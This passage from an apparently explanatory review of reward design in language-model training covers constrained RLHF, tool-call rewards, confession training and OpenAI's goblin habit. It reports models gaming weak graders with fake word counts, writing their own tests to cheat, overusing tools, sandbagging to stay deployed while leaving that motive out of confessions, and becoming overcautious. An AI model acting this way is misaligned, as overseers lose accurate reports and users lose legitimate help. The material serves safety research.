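where p is the policy's probability of each output. This is the unbounded loss that can wreck a model in unlearning, so its weight a needs care. Values of 0.1 to 0.2 usually worked best. Larger ones damaged average performance too much, and smaller ones did less to suppress bad outputs.

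Zhao and colleagues first tried scoring the bad outputs against each other, which failed. If three bad outputs have rewards of −5, −6 and −7, their mean is −6, so the first has an advantage of +1 and training makes it more likely. The policy soon learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst.

### What RePULSe achieved

The clearest result comes from a toy experiment with DistilGPT2, a very small language model. The researchers trained it on one prompt, "This man is a", and allowed at most two tokens of output, so they could calculate the exact total probability of a list of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. But the reward was a poor measure of quality, and without a KL anchor the RePULSe model wrote phrases such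 as "member member".

Two larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 training prompts and a KL anchor. Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the proposal, so its policy received half as many updates. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance (reward minus the KL penalty) and the rate of bad outputs, though for the smaller model the gain appeared only where that rate was already low. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only ten prompts.

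These tests used too few samples to measure a one-in-a-million rate: 50,000 for each small model and 10,000 for each larger one. The outputs counted as bad were roughly the worst 0.01% of samples for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger one. The same reward model supplied the training rewards and identified the bad outputs, so the tests could miss harmful outputs that it scores too highly.

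RePULSe may also work less well on models that rarely misbehave, where developers need it most, because these models give the proposal few examples to learn from. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the KL anchor, which left the policy more to learn, RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had twice as many updates. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if it leaked, because developers deliberately train it to be harmful.

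*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study, looked for rare inputs that trigger a chosen output. It notes that using importance sampling to reduce risk in this setting amounts to standard adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that break the model and train on them. RePULSe can complement this search by looking for rare bad outputs to those prompts.

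### A penalty that adjusts itself

After finding bad outputs, developers must still decide how heavily to penalise them. They can guess a fixed penalty before training, or specify how much harm is acceptable and let the software adjust the penalty during training.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this with a language model. They trained one scorer for helpfulness and another for harm, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training then maximises

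average helpfulness − λ · (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ determines how many points of helpfulness one point of cost cancels out. The software updates it repeatedly by the rule

new λ = λ · e^(k · λ · (average cost − limit))

where k is a step size. The table uses the settings from their third round of training (λ starts at 1, k is 0.04 and the limit is −3) with invented costs.

| Average cost | Cost minus limit | Calculation | New λ |
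|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 · e^(0.04 · 1 · 5) | 1.22 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.22 · e^(0.04 · 1.22 · 2) | 1.35 |
| −6 | −3 | 1.35 · e^(0.04 · 1.35 · (−3)) | 1.15 |

The penalty weight λ rises while the amount of unwanted behaviour is above the limit and falls once it is below. If λ settles at one value, the model ends up training under an ordinary fixed penalty, so the method's main advantage is that it finds how large that penalty needs to be.

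Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured safety too much. Even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the multiplier, because the researchers also collected new human ratings and retrained both scorers in each round. From the second round on, they added prompts from people who had tried to make the model misbehave.

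A limit on average cost does almost nothing to reduce very rare harm. If one response in a million has a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of −5, the average is −4.999985, well below the limit of −3, so λ falls towards zero. Limiting the frequency of harm instead brings back the sampling problem. In a batch of 4,096, the measured rate is either zero or at least 244 per million, so with a target of one per million, λ would drift downwards through hundreds of batches and then jump.

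### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

Averages can hide common harm too. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

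The paper's method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(cost, 0), so safe responses count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The table compares the paper's example with a second, invented model.

| | Cost, prompt 1 | Cost, prompt 2 | Average cost | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' example | −10 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second model | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | 0 |

The first model looks safer by average cost, although only the second gives two safe responses. Using the average also encourages needless caution. If the first model made its safe response even more guarded, lowering that response's cost to −20, the cost of its other response could rise to 15 without changing the average. Counting only violations removes this incentive.

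The two methods also update the multiplier, λ, differently. With λ at 1 and a step size of 0.04, Safe RLHF's rule would lower it to 0.90 for the first model. RePO adds the step size times the average violation, which raises it to 1.10. Under RePO, λ never falls, but it has an upper limit. This need not make the model ever more cautious, because RePO penalises only unsafe responses and trains safe ones purely for helpfulness.

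Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models against Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that limits average cost.

| Model and training | Safe according to the cost scorer | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
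| Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

A low average cost can hide unsafe responses. The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.50, far below zero, yet 9.4% of its responses scored above zero. RePO was the safest method according to both the cost scorer and GPT-4, and GPT-4's agreement matters because the cost scorer had also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 still considered more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, and the table doesn't count needless refusals separately. RePO also has to sample an unsafe response before it can penalise it, so it stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones in the average but doesn't solve the shortage of unsafe examples when they are rare.

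*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a similar idea to training on examples. Its method requires the model's probability of refusing to exceed a threshold on every unsafe prompt, and otherwise keeps the model close to a helpful one.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that limits on individual responses make training brittle, because the worst responses dominate it. Their method applies a fixed penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, but costs run from 0 to 1, which restricts how much each safe response can offset. With a limit of 0.1, it takes nine responses with a cost of 0 to offset one with a cost of 1.

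Human reviewers compared responses to 1,172 prompts and judged those from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times. However, Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost scorer, so the new penalty may not explain the difference. The old scorer was so strict that it marked only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. With such a scorer, an adaptive multiplier could keep rising long after the responses had become safe.

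### Slow reactions and biased scores

An adaptive multiplier can overshoot even with a perfect scorer. In the worked example, λ rose in the second update although the cost was already falling, and it peaked just before the cost dropped well below the limit. A strong penalty at that point can make a model overcautious. As λ then falls, harmful outputs can return, which starts the cycle again.

The basic rule accumulates past violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fix from control engineering, a PID controller, which also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. This reduces oscillation and overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. It reports less oscillation than both the basic rule and PID, but only in simulated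 environments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each situation its own multiplier and stabilises the updates. It reports fewer violations during training on eight simulated tasks. These results don't show how much oscillation harms language models.

Even a steady multiplier doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF and proposes a constraint that holds with a stated level of confidence. With ordinary sampling, however, a developer needs about three million samples with no bad outputs to be 95% confident that their rate is below one in a million.

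The most informative recent test concerns errors in the scorer. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on requests that combined text and images. One multiplier enforced a 10% limit on harmful help, and another a 10% limit on refusing harmless requests.

The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the measured rate would have stayed above the 10% target even if the model had never refused. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, although the model refused only about 2% of harmless prompts. The resulting pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. If a scorer instead understates a rate, the constraint can have no effect, because the measured rate is within the limit from the start.

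Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses. The averages below come from three runs of each method, tested on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless prompts that looked risky.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

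Refusals rose by about three prompts in 100, and on a larger set of 400 harmless requests the rate was at most 2%. Both limits apply to the training prompts, so they don't guarantee the same rates on other prompts. When Han set the limit on harm at 5% in another test, 6.5% of responses to the adversarial prompts were harmful.

The limits also need a suitable version of GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier, just as it cancels the size of a fine. In runs with this division, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was 10.2%, no better than without limits. The runs with limits in the table avoid this by scaling the reward and the penalty separately before combining them. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same when training robots.

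Han's correction reduced the scorer's average error to about one percentage point, which is adequate for a 10% limit. With a limit of one in a million, the same error would be 10,000 times the limit, so the multiplier would respond almost entirely to the scorer's mistakes.

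## Rewarding an action that is only sometimes right: tool calls and confessions

Rewarding an action can make a model overuse it, just as a penalty can make a model too cautious. AI agents often make tool calls, which are uses of other software such as a search engine or a calculator. A developer who wants an agent to check its facts might give it a small reward for every search. The agent may then search for things it already knows, which wastes time and money and can bring in misleading material.

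### What a search is worth

In the invented examples below, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The last three columns give the average gain or loss from making one search.

| Question | Right without searching | Right after searching | Bonus of 0.1 per search | Charge of 0.05 | Charge of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 99% | 99% | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
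| A familiar fact with misleading search results | 95% | 90% | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| A half-remembered date | 60% | 75% | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Last week's news | 10% | 80% | +0.80 | +0.65 | +0.50 |

With the bonus, the agent gets the most reward by searching every time, even when searching makes it less accurate. Repeated searches also add reward, and ten useless ones add as much as a right answer. The penalty of 0.2 stops the useless searches but also stops one that would raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. The penalty of 0.05 works for all four questions, though it would stop any search that added less than five percentage points.

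### A search agent that learned to look careful

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The first reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Performance levelled off at around step 2,000, below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. This was partly because a limit on turns cut the agent off before it could make a second or third search. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that needed several facts.

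Verma then rewarded good conduct as well. The new reward was f + c, where f is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words matched the reference answer, and c is a score for conduct. The conduct score was a bonus for grounding (using words that appear in the retrieved passages) minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls.

At step 500, about 26.8% of answers exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. Searching once and copying from the results earned the bonus and kept the penalties low, whether or not the answer was right. At step 1,302 training collapsed, and the agent produced overlong responses that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training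 collapsed again at step 1,416.

The repair was to reward conduct only to the extent that the answer was right:

reward = f + f · σ(f) · c, where σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The multiplier on c, called a gate, is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a right one. The following comparison of the two rewards uses invented conduct scores.

| Response | f | c | Parts added | Gated |
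|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but well grounded | 0 | +0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Half right, with no credit for conduct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right, after wasteful searching | 1 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Right and well grounded | 1 | +0.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Simply adding the parts of the reward gives the wrong answer a higher score than the half-right one. With the gate, the half-right answer scores higher, and Verma reports that the agent stopped giving up accuracy for better conduct. But in a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, so adding the parts can't fully explain the earlier collapses.

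The gate has two weaknesses. If the agent is almost never right, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the conduct score. The gate also multiplies the penalties, so a wrong answer after 20 searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one.

### Spamming without a bonus

An agent can overuse a tool even when it isn't directly rewarded for using it. When Verma removed the conduct score and rewarded only f, the agent made far more searches than it needed, many of them near-duplicates, without becoming more accurate. Verma stopped the run at about step 600. The agent probably searched too much because an extra search occasionally helps and carries no penalty.

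Verma credits the search penalty with preventing this, but that run also lacked the grounding bonus and the other penalties. A run that removed only the search penalty stopped at about step 250, too early to tell whether Verma is right. Verma's chapter on spamming gives no call counts, and each of these results appears to come from a single run.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. Early tests used about 36 questions per benchmark, and if the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% came from six tests of that size, chance could explain much of it. Later tests used 500 questions per benchmark, but two of them gave different averages for the best agent, 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

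*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) provides clearer evidence from an agent that uses chemistry software. One reward gave the agent credit for making all the tool calls a question needed and did not penalise extra calls. With this reward, the agent made an average of 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed, and about half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of cases, it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. Rewards that also depended on the share of the agent's calls that were needed brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

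### Gated bonuses can still spread

Paying a bonus for tool calls only when the answer is right doesn't make useless calls unprofitable. If the agent is right with probability p₀ without a call and p₁ with one, and the bonus is b, calling pays when

p₁ · (1 + b) > p₀

With b = 0.1, a call that lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% still pays, because 0.90 · 1.1 is 0.99.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus of this kind on an agent that answers questions about images. The share of responses with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only modestly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that a gated bonus of 0.1 made one model call its tool more often, both on questions it would otherwise get wrong and on questions it could already answer. A second model, which could already use the tool, changed much less.

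However, gating doesn't always lead to overuse. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding useful calls only when the answer was right led to few calls and little exploration, while rewarding them regardless of the answer led to many redundant calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) combines a gated bonus with a cap, so searches beyond the thirtieth add no further reward.

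### Charging for calls

Penalising tool calls can eliminate tool use altogether. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a model to reason about scientific images and at first gave full marks for efficiency to responses with no tool calls. The model learned never to make one. The revised reward gave no efficiency marks for zero calls, full marks for one and fewer for each extra call. The model started using its tools again, but the new reward also favours one call when none is necessary.

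GRPO's scaling makes the effect of a penalty hard to predict. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question, two with a search and two without, and each search reduces the reward by 0.05. If one attempt of each kind is right, the right answers have advantages of +1.05 without a search and +0.95 with one, and the wrong answers have −0.95 and −1.05, so the penalty has little effect. If all four attempts are right, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and the advantages are +1 without a search and −1 with one.

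The same thing happens if all four attempts are wrong. The agent may need to search more on such a question, but the penalty trains it to search less.

Penalising tool calls only when the final answer is right avoids this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) deducted 0.05 points per call from right answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of turns with a tool call fell from 6.83 to 2.77 at comparable accuracy.

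Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, also noticed that a small penalty on tool calls has almost no effect because differences in accuracy outweigh it, while a large one suppresses useful calls. They calculate a separate advantage for efficiency, comparing each right answer only with other right answers to the same question. The agent therefore learns to drop a call only if another attempt succeeded with fewer calls, although a lucky guess also counts as a success.

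Their image-reasoning agent used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and was more accurate on one image benchmark (82.0% compared with 79.2%). Raising the weight on efficiency from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks tested, so even a separate penalty can be too large.

Another option is to penalise only excess tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows each task 1.5 times the number of calls it needs, so a task that needs four calls can use six without penalty. Removing the penalty for excess calls lowered the average score across three benchmarks by about nine points. The method requires training tasks for which the developer knows how many calls are necessary.

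### Learning when to ask

Asking the user a question is also only sometimes useful. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested this with shopping conversations in which a request such as "What size is that jacket?" might refer to one item or several. The model gained 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. It could ask up to three questions, losing 0.1 points for each.

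If two jackets are equally likely to be the right one, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies it and then answering earns 0.9. If there is only one jacket, asking lowers the reward from 1 to 0.9. In general, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

| Model | Asked when unnecessary | Failed to ask when necessary | Average reward |
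|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.9% | 73.9% | 0.486 |
| Told to answer immediately | 0% | 100% | 0.584 |
| Trained on examples of ideal choices | 0% | 0% | 0.938 |
| The same, followed by GRPO (five runs) | 0% | 0% | 0.926 |
| The same, with a separately trained chooser (five runs) | 0% | 0.1% | 0.940 |

The penalty for asking didn't make the model always ask or never ask. But in one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions and answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more. GRPO assigned a single advantage to the whole conversation, so a useful question and a redundant one received the same credit. The method in the last row avoids this by freezing the language model and training a small component to choose between asking and answering at each turn.

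This test made it easy to tell when to ask, because the model saw a list of possible items, and the list contained only one item when no question was necessary. The GRPO results may also be less stable than they look. On a smaller development set, the model failed to ask 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points, which would be consistent with one run in five never asking.

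A model that rarely asks questions may need a bonus to start asking them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), an agent trained without either of the paper's two rewards for asking did so for only 8.7% of ambiguous requests and 3.5% of clear ones. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) base the bonus on how useful the question is, in a system that checks messages between cooperating agents. A question gains a point if it settles the matter and loses one if another question has to follow. They also penalise repeated questions. Removing that penalty lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark from 83.55% to 81.34% and made the system slower.

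### Why confessions have their own reward

A model should admit a fault only when there is one. Rewarding every admission could lead it to invent faults, but it would learn to hide real ones if it were penalised for those it admits.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to avoid both problems. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, so falsely admitting a violation should lose points, just as falsely denying one does.

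The confession's score doesn't affect the answer's reward. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and earns 1 point for its answer, and a report that the grader accepts earns another 0.5. If admitting to cheating took away the point for the answer, an honest report would leave the model with 0.5 in total, while a successful denial would leave it with 1.5. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point either way and can gain more only by having its report accepted. It also has no incentive to cheat just to have something to confess, because a good confession doesn't raise the answer's reward.

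In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confessions to a tip line on which people can report themselves and keep what they gained. The drawback is that a confession does not discourage cheating. Like a confidence report, a confession gives the developer information about an answer without changing the answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it then failed to confess. The same 4.4% would mean that 8.8% of violations went unconfessed if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, or 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

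### A grader that could be fooled

OpenAI also tested training with a weak grader. The model had to write text with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required number, such as "(12)", whatever their actual length. The grader's scores rose while true accuracy fell.

The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the rules.

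Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the chances of success. If an honest solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a denial might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should readily accept an admission when the model can point to the sentence with the wrong number of words.

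### When there was nothing to confess

Barak and colleagues checked for false confessions using a newer version of the training. When the misbehaviour being tested for hadn't occurred, the model usually said so or didn't mention it, and training changed this only slightly. Confession training therefore doesn't seem to have made the model confess indiscriminately, though the post charts these results without giving exact rates.

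Violations are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in tests that provoke them, so even a low rate of false confessions could make most confessions false. If a model broke its instructions in one answer out of 1,000, confessed to 95% of these violations and falsely confessed after 2.5% of its other answers, fewer than 4% of its confessions would be true.

Models differ widely in how often they admit to habits that nobody trained them to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about such habits, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. When asked about each of four habits, Llama-3.3-70B admitted to it 17.5–20% of the time, while two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. Each figure is based on 40 questions, and some admissions may have been true, since an ordinary model can invent a citation without being trained to.

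### Faults the grader can't recognise

The main objection concerns faults that are hard to recognise even after the model has explained them. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and d the chance that it catches a concealed fault. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one 0, confessing earns a on average and concealing earns 1 − d. Suppose the model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The grader would catch this only 1% of the time without a confession, and would wrongly reject an honest confession 10% of the time. Concealing the tampering then earns 0.99 on average, more than the 0.90 for confessing.

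Barak and colleagues argue that checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for every fault, and that the model can provide evidence more easily when the misbehaviour is more blatant and deliberate. This reply is good when the cheating is blatant. The word-count experiment supports it, but anyone can count the words in a sentence once the model has pointed to it, so the experiment doesn't test faults that are hard to check even after the model admits them.

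In Barak and colleagues' test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), confessions became less complete after training. The model had a reason to keep its score below 50%, because a higher score would have prevented its deployment. In most of the failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so in order to be deployed. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may answer every question in the report honestly and still omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about but that a monitor of its written reasoning might notice.

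A developer could make concealment riskier by giving the grader more computing time, or by planting faults in training tasks and identifying them to the grader. A larger penalty for omissions would also help, but only if the grader sometimes catches them. In the tampering example, honesty earns a higher expected reward than concealment once the penalty exceeds 9 points. If the grader caught only one concealed fault in 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 99 points. Unless false admissions were also penalised, a penalty that large would encourage the model to confess to anything the grader might mark as a fault.

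## Writing habits: OpenAI's goblins and penalties on style

Developers deliberately reward tool calls and confessions, but rewards can also encourage unintended habits. Even a harmless habit becomes a problem when it recurs across many conversations. The best-documented example is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

### A reward for sounding nerdy

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming at the time, but OpenAI investigated after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

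The goblin mentions were concentrated in responses to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In Nerdy's system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), OpenAI asked the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it.

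OpenAI then compared outputs sampled during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful writing also favoured creature metaphors, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

### From one personality to all of them

Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, which would produce this pattern. For example, if training adds 1.6 to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin in every context, a rate of 1% rises to about 5% and a rate of 0.01% rises to about 0.05%. Refusals spread to harmless prompts in much the same way.

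The habit can also spread through reused text. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for further training. If those outputs mention goblins more often, the next round of training makes goblins more likely with any prompt. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

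OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence can't separate the two routes or rule out another cause. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, though with examples instead of rewards. They fine-tuned small open models on responses that all mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, then tested them with other prompts.

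How much the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points. In general, a habit spread less if the training prompt had moved the model's internal state further from its default.

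Earlier training could remove this protection. Across three non-default training prompts, the models mentioned goblins in an average of only 0.4% of responses outside the training prompt. When the models had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the average was 68.0%, up from 46.4% after that first stage alone. This fits OpenAI's account of reused text, since further Nerdy training could have spread the habit more easily once ordinary training data contained goblins. The rates don't carry over to ChatGPT, because every training example in this test mentioned a goblin.

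Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL anchor that applied only to responses without a system prompt. They averaged it over the starting model's outputs. With this anchor, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of responses with the training prompt, but in only 4.5% of responses with other prompts.

A further experiment used rewards to train Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own test to fool the grader. After standard GRPO, it cheated in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. An anchor on the default prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2% with every prompt tested. Accuracy with the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after standard GRPO and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL anchor also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These accuracy figures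 varied by several points between runs.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell, but the habit remained in the model. Given the shares above, one would expect mentions to fall by about two-thirds if Nerdy users simply began receiving ordinary responses.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data. Removing the reward stops further encouragement of these words, but without the filtering, models would still train on old outputs that contain them. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the two changes, so their relative importance is unknown.

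Both came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces the text, which bans talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed this instruction shortly after the model's release, before OpenAI had explained it. An instruction takes effect immediately and is easy to remove, but it only affects conversations that include it.

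The exception for relevant creatures is important because it protects legitimate uses. When OpenAI looked for other overused animals, it found that raccoons and pigeons were part of the habit but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If 80% of frog mentions answered a real question about frogs, a penalty on the word would hit four useful responses for every bad one, and a model might learn to avoid the subject. Even "goblin" belongs in some fantasy stories. The fault is the repeated use of an irrelevant metaphor across conversations, though any single instance may be charming. Counting words is a good way to notice this habit, but it doesn't distinguish irrelevant metaphors from legitimate uses.

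Banning some words can also lead a model to overuse others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* and found that the models kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. When the prompt banned a list of common names, the models overused new names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

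In their alternative, which has no fixed list, the model proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability. The software then multiplies each probability by e^(−λ · s), where s measures how common those names have already been and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full method cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, a reduction of 95%. Asking for several suggestions cut repetition by 89% by itself.

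OpenAI doesn't report penalising goblins during training, so its case is evidence of how a reward can spread a habit but doesn't show whether a penalty would have removed it. *Antislop* (2025) trains models against overused phrases by making the first token of each phrase less likely until another continuation becomes more likely. Mozo Quesada and colleagues put the method's effectiveness at about 90%, with less than 1% loss of quality. A version without training backs up and rewrites whenever a banned phrase appears, but this cuts output speed by 69–96%. Both versions need someone to identify the phrases first.

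### Penalties written during training

A developer can't list every bad habit in advance, because many appear only during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model look for these habits while training runs. They tested this method, Dynalize, on short stories and replies to people seeking counselling. In both tasks, the main reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

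Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, and sees which ones the reward model scored above average. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses, since training already discourages the others. A proposed penalty must have examples from at least two prompts and must not duplicate an active one. At most one new penalty is accepted each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the full list, and the reward becomes

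reward = reward model's score − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

The software drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

Catching a habit early matters because training compares responses to the same prompt. If four of 16 otherwise equal responses have the habit, a penalty of 0.5 gives those four an advantage of −0.375 and the rest +0.125. (Dynalize doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) If all 16 have it, every score falls by 0.5 and the penalty has no effect.

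In the story-writing run, Dynalize found 15 habits over 200 steps. The first was dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself, and the second was garbled text, including stray Chinese characters. Later ones included stakes that grew to a cosmic scale, villains who changed their minds after one short speech, and twists revealing that a harmful act had secretly saved lives.

The table compares training with and without the penalties. The late figures are averages over steps 150–200.

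| Training | Reward model's score, late | Benchmark score, best | Benchmark score, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

In both tasks, the penalties lowered the reward model's score and improved results on the separate benchmark, as one would expect if they were removing tricks instead of good writing. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks. Two other judges agreed with it on counselling, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for stories. They also do not compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties used from the start.

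On prompts outside the training data, almost every story from the model trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the subject. None of the 15 penalties bans that word. The closest one penalises the underlying fault, inflated stakes, so it would still allow a story set in space. The habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum that supplied the prompts, grew from 1% to 59%.

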